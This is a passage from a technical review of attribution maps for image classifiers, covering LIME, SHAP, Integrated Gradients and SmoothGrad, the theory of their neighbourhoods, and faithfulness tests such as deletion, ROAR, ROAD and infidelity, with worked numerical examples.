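The new neighbourhood may be odd, because its far end is the input where the surrogate is least accurate, which could be a picture of coloured static. The theorem therefore does not show that two neighbourhoods a user might care about must conflict. The overlap figures for InceptionV3 are better evidence of such a conflict, since both methods compare the photograph with the same replacement image. If f is linear, d is zero and the theorem imposes no limit.

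### Model recovery

Han and colleagues use this special case to propose a criterion for choosing a method. If the classifier is of the same type as the surrogate, the explanation should return the classifier itself for at least some setting of the noise. They call this model recovery.

For a linear classifier with weights w, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return w and pass. Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion return w multiplied by the input values and fail. They fail because their loss gives the surrogate the multipliers or the ones and zeros instead of the altered image. Correcting this turns gradient times input into the plain gradient and removes the final multiplication from Integrated Gradients.

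The correction does not always fix LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. If the score is sin(πx), where x is the pixel's value, it is zero both at the original value of 1 and at a replacement value of 0. A method that tests only these two values cannot detect that the score rises to 1 between them, even if its surrogate is also a sine function.

For continuous data, Han and colleagues recommend SmoothGrad, the gradient, C-LIME, or the corrected versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. They reserve LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion for data that are binary to begin with. Pixel values are close to continuous, so this advice would rule out the standard perturbation methods for photographs.

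That conclusion assumes the goal is to recover the classifier's weights. Fong and Vedaldi objected to gradient maps because those weights are the same for every image. The weights multiplied by the pixel values describe what a particular image contributed, and anyone who knows the pixel values can divide them out wherever they are not zero. The criterion is more useful as a warning about regions, because a single number for a superpixel of 1,000 pixels cannot recover 1,000 weights, whatever loss is used.

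### Three experiments on tables

Han and colleagues tested their results on two data sets, neither of which contains images. One has 2,938 records of health and economic data by country, with 20 features, for predicting life expectancy. The other has 9,871 applications for home equity credit, with 24 features, for predicting whether applicants keep up their payments. They trained one linear or logistic model and three neural networks on each data set, and explained predictions for 100 randomly chosen test points.

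In the first experiment they ran seven methods twice, once with standard software and once by minimising the loss given in their scheme. The two versions of each method gave very similar explanations. The distances between methods also formed two clusters, one containing SmoothGrad and the gradient, and the other containing LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. The clusters thus separated methods that nudge the features from methods that move them towards zero, rather than perturbation methods from gradient methods.

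The second experiment used linear regression on the life expectancy data and confirmed the algebra of model recovery. SmoothGrad and the gradient recovered the weights, and the other five methods recovered the weights multiplied by the inputs.

The third experiment altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed, with a smaller change counting as better. When these features were set to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When normal noise was added instead, SmoothGrad and the gradient did best. Each group did best on the kind of alteration it had been built from, which is a problem for anyone who uses such tests to rank methods.

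All of this is easier with 20 columns of numbers than with photographs, because a column can be set to zero without first choosing regions, and it is less obvious how to remove a region from an image. The proofs also apply to images, but the clustering might not.

### Which neighbourhood to want

The scheme accounts well for disagreement between explanations. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. If the methods approximate the classifier on different altered inputs, they can all be accurate and still rank the features differently.

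Some disagreement has causes other than the choice of neighbourhood. Two runs of the same method differ if they use too few altered images, and a linear surrogate may fit badly even in its own neighbourhood. Han and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, LIME software does not test the surrogate on altered images held out from fitting. Without such a test, a user cannot tell whether explanations disagree because their neighbourhoods differ or because a surrogate fits badly.

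Han and colleagues leave the choice of neighbourhood to the context. Once someone has chosen the altered images and the loss, the best surrogate follows from the mathematics, but that choice depends on the question. A radiologist who suspects that a classifier relies on a hospital's watermark needs X-rays without the watermark, while an engineer worried about camera noise needs slightly noisy copies. Because the two are asking different questions, one's map cannot replace the other's.

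Sarpong and Commey take much the same position in their 2026 survey. They argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to choices such as the reference image and the distribution of altered inputs, and they ask researchers to report those choices. Reporting them makes a map reproducible, but the choices may still be unsuitable for the question.

### When a map does no better than guessing

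Choosing a method with attractive mathematical properties can make matters worse. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions. Linearity here means that if the classifier is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

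Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a user can infer from an attribution map how the score responds to a slight change in one feature, for example whether it rises or falls. They treat this as a hypothesis test and judge the user's inference by its worst performance across all the models the user considers possible. A user who ignores the map and answers "falls" with probability p is right with probability p when the score falls and 1 − p when it rises. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for complete and linear methods, no rule for reading the map is guaranteed to do better than such guessing.

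The one-pixel image makes the reason visible. With only one pixel, completeness forces its value to be f(2) − f(0). Consider three classifiers that all score 0 at pixel value 0 and 1 at pixel value 2:

- min(x, 1) is flat at 2.
- x/2 is rising at 2.
- A classifier that climbs to 2 at pixel value 1 and then drops back to 1 is falling at 2.

All three classifiers get the value 1. A pixel can also get the value 0 even when the score depends on it. The classifier |x − 1| scores 1 at both x = 0 and x = 2, so its pixel gets 0, although the score rises steeply at x = 2. The gradient is different for each of the four classifiers.

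The general proof relies on the same freedom. A sufficiently flexible class of models, such as neural networks of reasonable size, includes models that match any given behaviour near the photograph but differ enough further away to give the attribution any desired value. The baseline must lie outside the small range that the user asks about, as a black image normally does. Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average, not only in the worst case, for polynomial models and in experiments on eight data sets that include images.

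Unexpectedly, the problem affects methods from both families, since the theorem covers both KernelSHAP, a perturbation method, and Integrated Gradients, a path method. It does not cover LIME and occlusion, which are not complete, but they may still have the problem. In the four-region example, the total difference is 0.8, while equal-weight LIME's values add up to 0.6 and occlusion's to 0.

The theorem concerns small changes to a feature near its current value. A Shapley value can still be correct for the question it was defined to answer, but it can mislead a reader who uses it to answer a different one. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of survival. For questions like this, they recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on inputs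 with the relevant changes, which is perturbation without the step that condenses the results into a map.

### What an explanation rules out

Even a correct local explanation may reveal little about the classifier's behaviour elsewhere. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an informative explanation by comparing two sets of functions. The first contains every function that the user considers possible and that makes the observed prediction. The second contains only the functions in the first set that would also produce the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if the second set is less complex than the first.

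They measure the complexity of a set of functions by how well it can fit noise. A coin toss labels each of n random inputs +1 or −1, and the fit is how closely the best function in the set can match those labels. The Rademacher complexity is the average fit over many such draws.

By this standard, the gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the classifier is differentiable and has scores between −1 and 1. One can alter any such function in a tiny area around the photograph to give it the required gradient there, without changing its values at the n random inputs. Knowing the gradient therefore rules out some functions, but the remaining ones can fit noise as well as the full set could. SHAP depends on much more of the input space, yet Günther and colleagues prove that it is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

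Both SHAP and the gradient become informative for simpler functions. For SHAP, limiting the depth of the trees suffices if n is large enough. For the gradient, the user must know both that its size is limited and that it cannot change too quickly from one input to the next.

The definition is strict. By the same argument, the exact scores of 1,000 altered images would be uninformative about a differentiable function, because whatever those scores are, the function can do almost anything between those points. Yet few people would call the scores worthless. Trained image classifiers are also a much narrower set than all differentiable functions, though nobody knows how to describe that set exactly. Günther and colleagues work with tabular data and leave images to later research. They point out that networks trained to resist small alterations often have more readable gradients, which fits their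 result on slowly changing gradients.

They propose to remedy this by publishing more than one map. A developer could also state how much the gradient varies within a given distance of the photograph, which makes the gradient informative even for functions that are not smooth elsewhere. Averaging over noise does not replace this guarantee. Agarwal and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad's explanation can change by at most G/(2σ) per unit of distance between two images, where G is the classifier's largest gradient and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Every classifier with gradients up to G satisfies this bound, so a stable SmoothGrad map may reflect the averaging rather than anything about the classifier.

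## How can a map be tested if the test also alters the image?

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that there is no correct answer to compare a map with, because if we knew which pixels mattered, we would not need the map. Most tests of faithfulness therefore check what should happen if the map is right. Removing its highest-ranked pixels should lower the class score quickly, and removing its lowest-ranked pixels should barely change it.

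### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test sorts the pixels by their value on the map. It replaces the top tenth, for instance with the image's average colour, and records the network's score for the class it originally predicted. It repeats this with each successive tenth until it has replaced every pixel. The result is the average of the recorded scores, and lower is better.

An insertion test starts from the empty image and restores the most important pixels first, so a higher average is better. A test that removes the least important pixels first uses the same images in reverse order, provided both tests use the same replacement for missing pixels. Pihlgren and Främling therefore treat the two as equivalent. Many papers call all these tests pixel flipping.

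Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, combine both orders in the Symmetric Relevance Gain:

SRG = mean score (least important first) − mean score (most important first)

In the four-region example, where any one dog keeps the score at 0.9, a map that ranks A, B and C above the wall D gives these scores:

| Regions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean |
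|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least important first (D, C, B, A) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Most important first (A, B, C, D) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.58 |

The SRG is 0.16. A map that ranks D first gets −0.16, and one that ranks it second or third gets 0. Random rankings also average 0. No ranking of these four regions can exceed 0.16, although the theoretical maximum is 1. SRG is therefore better for comparing maps of one classifier on the same images than for comparing classifiers.

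These tests use only the order of the regions. LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE give region A very different values, but all three rank the dogs above the wall, so all three get 0.16. The occlusion map is blank in this example, so its result depends on how the software breaks ties. Pihlgren and Främling break ties in an arbitrary fixed order.

### Maps tested on their own ground

The altered images in a test form their own neighbourhood, so a map computed from similar images has an advantage. Han and colleagues saw this on tabular data, where each group of methods did best on the kind of alteration it was built from. The advantage is greatest for mask searches, because a search for the smallest successful deletion minimises almost the same quantity that a deletion test measures. Artefacts that fool the network therefore improve the map's test score.

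A gradient-based map can benefit from artefacts too. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) ran a deletion test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, filling the gaps with a simple inpainting algorithm. With Integrated Gradients, the score fell fastest at first but then stalled. The review links this pattern to adversarial examples, an effect it did not find with occlusion or relevance propagation.

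Blücher and colleagues measured how much a map's score improves when the map and the test replace pixels in the same way. They computed Shapley values for ResNet-50 with four replacements: the average colour, pixels from a random training image, a colour drawn from the photograph itself, and cv2, an inpainting algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels into the gap. They then ran the test with each replacement. The matching Shapley values had the highest SRG in three tests and came second by 0.0015 in the fourth. Mismatched replacements lowered SRG by at most 0.072.

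In the test with cv2, Shapley values computed with the same replacement scored 0.47, and the lowest-scoring mismatched ones scored 0.40. The best of the other methods scored 0.35. Blücher and colleagues conclude that the choice of replacement does not dominate the test. However, only the replacement was mismatched. All the Shapley values were still computed by removing superpixels, 25 per image, as in the test, so they kept part of their advantage over gradient methods.

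### When the altered images confuse the network

The score in a deletion test can also fall because the altered image is out of distribution. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this one of the most serious flaws of pixel flipping and includes random noise as a control. It attributes the fall in score both to the loss of the pixels' information and to the unnatural look of scattered gaps.

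Covering part of an image can also raise the classifier's score. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) covered part of a field in an aerial photograph with a black rectangle, and the network's confidence in "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. They conclude that faithfulness tests share the problems of perturbation methods.

Blücher and colleagues measure how well a network classifies such images with a score called R-OMS (reference-out-of-model-scope). They remove superpixels in random order and average the probability of the original class over all the steps. The score needs no attribution map and equals the average that a random ranking would get in a deletion test. In the four-region example, it is 0.70. A high R-OMS means the network still recognises the class in heavily altered images.

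The test has to use the score for the original class, because the network may be confident in a different class once the image is altered. If the replacement comes from another photograph, the prediction may change from "dog" to "duck" with high confidence. Plain patches can also trigger a class such as "checkerboard".

R-OMS depends most on the replacement. Blücher and colleagues measured the typical variation from each design choice as an interquartile range:

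| Choice | Variation in R-OMS |
|---|---|
| Replacement | 0.188 |
| Number of superpixels | 0.074 |
| Network | 0.055 |
| Shape of superpixels | 0.037 |

Two networks with the same architecture can respond differently to the same altered image. A ResNet-50 trained with a newer scheme that included many altered images kept recognising objects behind plain patches that confused the standard version. A person therefore cannot judge by eye whether an altered image is suitable for a test.

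However, a high R-OMS does not prove that the replacement removed anything. A replacement that left every pixel unchanged would score very high. Any filling that restores what was in the gap has the same problem to a lesser degree.

### Forty versions of one test

Blücher and colleagues then tested whether the way of removing pixels changes which methods rank highest. They made 40 versions of the test by combining five ways of replacing pixels, four numbers of superpixels from 25 to 5,000, and two versions of ResNet-50. They used 100 ImageNet photographs to rank six gradient and relevance methods and a random map.

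Removing the most important superpixels first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23. When patches of training images replaced the removed pixels, Integrated Gradients came first of three methods if the most important pixels were removed first, and last if the order was reversed. When a diffusion model filled the gaps with realistic content instead, these two positions were swapped. Anyone promoting a method could therefore choose a version of the test that favoured it.

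Sorting the 40 versions by R-OMS reveals some pattern in these results. The rankings agreed best at high R-OMS when the most important pixels were removed first, and at intermediate values when the least important were removed first. At very low R-OMS, the random map beat established methods in both orders.

SRG reduced the number of rankings to 7, and the remaining differences involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The reason is that a random ranking already scores R-OMS in both orders, which limits how much a good map can improve on it. A map can lower the average by at most R-OMS when the most important pixels are removed first, and raise it by at most 1 − R-OMS when the least important are removed first.

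Suppose, in the example with three dogs, that a harsher replacement confuses the classifier so much that covering any one dog lowers the score to 0.1. The table shows how much better the map that ranks the dogs above the wall does than a random ranking.

| Replacement | R-OMS | Gain, most important first | Gain, least important first | SRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
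| Harsher | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The map is equally good in both rows, but its gain differs threefold between them on each one-sided test. SRG adds the two gains, so the random baseline cancels out. In the experiments too, as R-OMS rose, methods differed more when the most important pixels were removed first (a correlation of 0.88) and less when the least important were removed first (−0.92). Across the 40 versions, the variance for relevance propagation was 0.0110 and 0.0128 on the two one-sided gains and 0.0005 on SRG.

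A measure can give consistent results and still be wrong. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, repeat an earlier warning that explanations can agree with each other and all be mistaken, and the same is true of rankings of methods. The 40 versions did not include a vision transformer, so it is unclear how far the result applies to one.

### Retraining the network

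Hooker and colleagues had proposed a different solution in 2018, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images, so that the altered test images resemble its training data. The more accuracy this network loses on the altered test images, the better the map.

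They support retraining with a control in which they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images altered in this way reached 63.53%. Most of the original fall therefore came from the altered images being unfamiliar to the network rather than from missing information.

They also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the class. A deliberately wrong ranking put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed in this order, so the wrong ranking looked good. When the model was retrained, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only the four informative ones remained.

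On three sets of photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better under ROAR than random rankings. Two other methods did far better. Both compute gradients over noisy copies of an image, and one combines their squares while the other takes their variance. The experiment required training five networks on each of 540 altered data sets.

The main objection is that ROAR tests a different network from the one the map explains. A faithful map of the wolf classifier that relied on snow marks the snow, but once the snow is removed, a new network can learn to recognise the animals instead. Accuracy stays high, so the faithful map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of some redundant information is removed.

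### Information in the shape of the gap

Retraining also creates a problem, because the network can learn from the shape of the removed area. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that predicts whether an object is on the left or right of the image. If the map correctly marks the object, removing the marked pixels leaves a gap on that side, and the retrained network can use the gap to predict the answer.

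They tested this on CIFAR-10 by training a network on nothing but the black-and-white masks, without any pixels from the photographs. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. They describe the leak with an identity from information theory:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Here C is the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image. I(x′; C) measures how much information the altered image contains about the class, which largely determines the new network's accuracy. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third can cancel the second, but is zero if the network can reconstruct the mask from the altered image, as it can when a single colour fills every gap.

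They address this by making the gaps hard to find. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. When neighbours are also missing, the software solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot detect the averages.

The comparison covered eight variants of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation on CIFAR-10. The table gives the rank correlation between the results of two versions of the test, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

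| Versions compared | Single colour | Noisy averages |
|---|---|---|
| Most vs least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most vs least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With vs without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With vs without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining now made little difference to the rankings, so Rong and colleagues dropped it. The resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), took 33 seconds for one method, compared with 3,903 for ROAR. ROAD also tests the network that the map explains, rather than a retrained one.

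The remaining disagreement between the two orders may be legitimate, because a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than important ones. The size of the gaps is a more practical concern. Rong and colleagues measured how well a network could detect filled pixels scattered at random. If the test removes a whole dog at once, filling the gap with averages leaves a smooth patch that a network may detect much more easily.

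### Blurring a map improves its score

Both tests also give better scores to smoother maps, although smoothness has nothing to do with the network. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing its own maps improved their ROAR results enough to match those of Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations.

Song, Cha and Seo examined the effect systematically in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; presented at a workshop in 2026). They blurred maps or replaced each value with the highest one nearby, then repeated the tests on three sets of images, with nine kinds of map and three removal rates. Blurring improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. Taking the local maximum improved it in 74 under ROAR and 76 under ROAD. Many of the differences were small, but their direction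 was consistent.

Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, because the blur has no access to it. Song and colleagues prove this with the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. They trace the better scores to the shape of the removed area. On photographs of birds, accuracy was 71% after removing a random half of the pixels and retraining, but 28% after removing one random rectangle of the same total area, although neither choice used the network. The rectangle lowered accuracy more because it can hide the whole bird, whereas a network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours.

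The smooth maps of RISE may therefore score better than speckled gradient maps in ROAR and ROAD only because of their texture. Averaging every map over the same superpixels before the test, as Blücher and colleagues do, removes much of this difference. They also mention training the classifier on occluded images from the start, which takes considerable computation. If the occlusions are placed at random during training, their shape cannot reveal the class.

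### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues' infidelity measure, introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), tests the values on a map and not only their order. It treats the map φ as a prediction of how the score will change when someone subtracts a change I from the image x:

infidelity = mean over I of ( φ · I − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )²

The product φ · I is the sum of each pixel's attribution times its change. Lower infidelity is better. In the four-region example, the blank occlusion map correctly predicts that removing one dog has no effect. It also predicts no change when all three dogs are removed, but the score falls by 0.8, so the squared error is 0.64.

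Which map has the lower infidelity depends on the neighbourhood, which is set by the choice of I, the change subtracted from the input. For the one-pixel classifier min(x, 1) at x = 2, the gradient is 0 and Integrated Gradients' average slope is 0.5. If I is always 2, the pixel goes to zero and the score falls by 1, so the gradient has an infidelity of 1 and the average slope has an infidelity of 0. If I is always 0.1, the score does not change, so the gradient has an infidelity of 0 and the average slope has an infidelity of 0.0025.

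Yeh and colleagues show that this holds more generally, since many existing explanations minimise infidelity for a particular choice of changes. They present this as support for the measure and use it to derive new explanations from new kinds of change. It also means that researchers cannot use infidelity to decide which method is more faithful until they have justified their choice of changes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) therefore includes the distribution of changes in the definition of the measure.

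### Why an object's outline is no substitute

A localisation test leaves the image unaltered and compares the map with an outline or box that a person drew around the object, for instance by measuring the share of the map's total value that lies inside. The test takes little computation and does not depend on a replacement, but like the pointing game it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. A faithful map of the wolf classifier that relied on snow would fail, while an edge detector might do well.

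The size of the object matters too. Klotz and colleagues tested ten measures on images taken from above, which often have no background and can be mostly filled by a single class. They found localisation measures unreliable for such classes. If farmland covers 90% of an image, even a random map has about 90% of its value inside the outline. Robustness measures and randomisation tests were more stable in their experiments, but they assess other properties, and a map that never changes would be perfectly robust without explaining anything.

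Recent papers often report several kinds of test together. Kim and colleagues, for example, evaluated their 2026 path method with deletion-style tests, retraining, a test designed to limit leakage, and localisation. A smooth map's shape can raise its score on more than one of these tests, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of independent tests.

An object's outline is a fairer standard when there is separate evidence that the classifier uses the object, such as training images whose backgrounds carried no information about the class. Even then, the classifier may need only a dog's head, in which case a faithful map would cover only a small part of the area inside the outline.

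## How wide should the neighbourhood be, and how many samples does it need?

In LIME, the kernel width and the probability p of keeping each region (0.5 in the standard software) together control how far the altered images lie from the photograph.

The usual advice is that choosing the width involves a trade-off. In a narrow neighbourhood, the surrogate model describes the classifier's behaviour close to the photograph, but few altered images carry much weight, so the map can change from one run to the next. A wide neighbourhood gives steadier maps, but they average the classifier's behaviour over images that have lost much of their content.

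### From nearly complete to nearly empty images

The four-region example, in which any one dog raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9, shows what the width does to a map. Region A makes a difference only when B and C are both missing, which happens with probability (1 − p)². If all altered images have equal weight, A's coefficient is

0.8 × (1 − p)²

| p | A's coefficient | Images without any dog, per 1,000 | Surrogate's typical error | R² |
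|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.125 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 125 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 0.72 | 857 | 0.06 | 0.95 |

As p approaches 1, the coefficient approaches 0, the occlusion value. As p approaches 0, the coefficient approaches 0.8, the effect of showing A alone. For any classifier, averaging the coefficient over all p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, which is 0.267 here.

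The width can reverse the sign of a coefficient. Suppose a classifier for "one dog" scores 1 if exactly one of two dogs is visible and 0 otherwise. The coefficient for each dog is 1 − 2p. It is −0.8 at p = 0.9, because removing one dog from a picture with both raises the score, and +0.8 at p = 0.1, because adding a dog to a picture with neither also raises it. At LIME's p = 0.5 the two effects cancel and the map is blank. According to the documentation of ELI5, a software library with its own version of LIME for text, neighbourhoods of different sizes can give opposite explanations.

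### Noise in a narrow neighbourhood

At p = 0.95, only one image in 8,000 lacks all three dogs. About 88% of runs with 1,000 altered images contain no such image, so every score is 0.9 and the map is blank. Most of the other runs contain exactly one, which raises A's coefficient to about 0.016, eight times its true value. At p = 0.5, about 125 of the 1,000 images lack all the dogs, and A's coefficient is typically within 0.013 of its true value, 0.2.

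In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) measured this trade-off on tabular data. They used R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces, and an index of how well the coefficients agree between repeated runs. On an artificial data set with one feature, R² fell and stability rose as they widened the kernel. The user therefore sets a minimum R², and OptiLIME searches for the widest kernel that still reaches it.

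They also applied the method to a medical table with 79 features for 14,407 people, with a target of 0.9. The two people whose explanations they show needed different kernel widths, which is a reason to doubt that one default suits every prediction.

The rule may not transfer to images. In the table above, R² is lowest close to the photograph, although the surrogate's typical error is also smallest there. The score hardly varies near the photograph, and it drops only in the rare cases where several regions disappear together, which a linear formula cannot reproduce. With LIME's coin tosses, widening the kernel moves the effective value of p from 1 towards 0.5, so R² would rise from 0 to only 0.43, short of the target of 0.9. A low R² can therefore mean either that the surrogate fits badly or that the score barely varies, and the typical error helps to distinguish the two.

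### GLIME's diagnosis

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, blame the kernel for much of LIME's instability. In their analysis, an altered image with s regions removed has the weight

exp(−s/σ²)

At a kernel width of σ = 0.25, each removed region multiplies an image's weight by e⁻¹⁶, or about one ten-millionth. An image that lacks 10 of its 20 regions has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. If a coin toss decides whether to keep each region, most sampled images lack about 10, and even the most complete of 1,000 samples typically lacks three or four.

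Such weights cause trouble because the penalty on large coefficients in LIME's regression does not shrink with the weights. If the weights add up to 10⁻²¹, prediction errors count for almost nothing compared with the penalty, and the best solution sets all the coefficients close to zero. Visani and colleagues described the same problem in 2020. They argue that LIME needs no penalty, since a classifier's outputs contain no random noise. This is only partly convincing, because the part of the outputs that a linear formula cannot reproduce acts much like noise when the altered images are a random sample.

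Tan and colleagues' remedy, GLIME-Binomial, builds the weights into the sampling. Since each removal multiplies the weight by the same factor, drawing images in proportion to their weight amounts to keeping each region independently with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²))

Every image then counts equally, and the coefficients approach the same limit as LIME's. GLIME-Gauss differs more from LIME because it adds normally distributed noise, as C-LIME does, instead of removing regions. It therefore needs nothing to replace removed regions. Two other variants use Laplace and uniform noise.

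### Results across random seeds

Tan and colleagues tested the methods on 100 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class. They ran each method with ten random seeds, keeping the superpixels fixed so that only the sampling of altered images varied. For each pair of runs they compared the 20 highest-ranked superpixels using the Jaccard index.

With ResNet18 and σ = 0.25, LIME's average was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 altered images, so two runs shared about 11 of their top 20 superpixels. GLIME-Binomial and GLIME-Gauss gave stable lists with 200 to 400 images. LIME's R² was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, and consistently lower than the GLIME variants'. Results were similar on a small Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer.

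In two further runs, giving all altered images equal weight made LIME more stable at the narrow widths, while dropping the penalty helped only a little. The tiny weights therefore seem to contribute more to the instability than the penalty does. Without the penalty, the regression depends on a handful of images and has no stable solution. Neither change made much difference at widths of 1 and 5.

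GLIME-Binomial's figures are harder to interpret. The table lists the reported Jaccard indices, the value of p the formula gives, and the resulting coefficient for A in the four-region example.

| σ | p | A's coefficient | Top-20 overlap, 128 images | Top-20 overlap, 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9999999 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.952 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.0003 | 0.596 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.06 | 0.533 | 0.725 |
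| 5 | 0.510 | 0.19 | 0.493 | 0.661 |

At σ = 0.25, the formula almost never removes a region. For a photograph with 60 superpixels, the chance that any of the 1,024 altered images differs from the original is about 0.7%. If the experiments followed the formula as printed, the classifier scored the same photograph repeatedly, and the surrogate had no variation to fit. Two runs can then agree because they break ties in the same order. The near-perfect overlap in the top row is therefore weak evidence that the map is informative.

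GLIME-Gauss has a similar problem. With 1,024 images, its overlap is 0.91 at both σ = 0.25 and σ = 5, although the noise is twenty times as strong at σ = 5. Evidently, we can learn little from a map's stability about which neighbourhood it describes.

Tan and colleagues also measured fidelity inside balls of different radii around the photograph, using the squared difference between the classifier's and the surrogate's outputs. For each noise level σ, the fit was best at a radius larger than σ. This is expected, because noise with standard deviation σ in each of D values has a total length of about σ√D. A user who wants a map for a given radius therefore cannot just set σ to that radius.

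In a small study with ten participants in each part, participants rated GLIME's maps above LIME's, by 3.37 to 2.96 out of 5 for correct predictions and 3.42 to 2.33 for wrong ones. Participants in the first part rated how well the maps matched their intuition, so their ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### One width, two distances

Tan and colleagues present σ = 0.25 as LIME's default for images, but the default weights are far larger than 10⁻⁷⁰. Under the cosine distance that Garreau and Mardaoui describe, an image missing half its regions has a weight of 0.50.

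The difference comes from the distance setting. LIME's image code uses cosine distance by default, while GLIME's experiments set it to L2 (Euclidean) distance. Tan and colleagues cite the original LIME paper for this choice, and SLDS LMU's *Chapter 13 LIME and Neighborhood*, part of an online textbook, also reports that Ribeiro and colleagues recommended Euclidean distance for images. But the width of 0.25 is meant for cosine distance. With s regions missing, the L2 distance between the vectors of ones and zeros is √s, or about 3.2 for 10 regions, so a width of 0.25 is far too narrow.

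The weights in the experiments may also differ from those in the analysis. The software's kernel divides the squared distance by twice the squared width, which would give a weight of about 10⁻³⁵ instead of 10⁻⁷⁰. Either value is too small to affect the regression.

With the real default, the penalty does almost no harm. The weights of 1,000 altered images add up to about 500, and the penalty shrinks a coefficient by less than 1%. A standard way to express how many samples the weights leave is the effective sample size:

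(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For 1,000 images with 20 regions, this is about 890 under the default cosine kernel and at most a few under the kernel in GLIME's analysis. GLIME's results at σ = 0.25 therefore apply to LIME when a user switches to L2 without changing the width, not to LIME with its default settings.

DEEL's Euclidean version of LIME comes with a warning that the width must suit the size of the input. Otherwise, all the weights can fall close to zero and produce poor maps or invalid numbers.

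LIME's default is still not perfectly stable. In GLIME's analysis, a width of about 3.8 would give a weight of 0.5 to an image that keeps half of its 20 regions, so the results at σ = 5 are the closest to the real default. At σ = 5, GLIME-Binomial keeps 51% of the regions and is nearly the same as LIME with equal weights. With 1,024 images its overlap is 0.661, which means that two runs share about 16 of their top 20 superpixels. With 128 images they share about 13, and DEEL's default is not much larger, at 150 images.

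The default kernel also does little to keep the neighbourhood local. With 100 superpixels, it raises the average number visible from 50 to only about 51, because coin tosses produce images with similar numbers of visible superpixels and the kernel gives those images similar weights.

The effect of the kernel width depends on the number of regions. In the four-region example, A's coefficient under the default kernel is about 0.05. If the software cut the wall into 17 pieces, making 20 regions in all, the coefficient would be about 0.17 for the same photograph and classifier. A kernel width therefore means little unless an experiment's report also gives the distance and the number of regions.

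### How many altered images are enough?

Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's coefficients settle down as the number of altered images n grows. Leaving out constants, for a classifier with scores between 0 and 1, the coefficients lie within ε of their limit with probability at least 1 − η if n is at least

ε⁻² × d⁷ × exp(4/ν²) × log(8d/η)

Here d is the number of regions and ν is the kernel width. Doubling the number of regions multiplies the bound by at least 128. Halving the width from 0.25 to 0.125 multiplies it by about 10⁸³.

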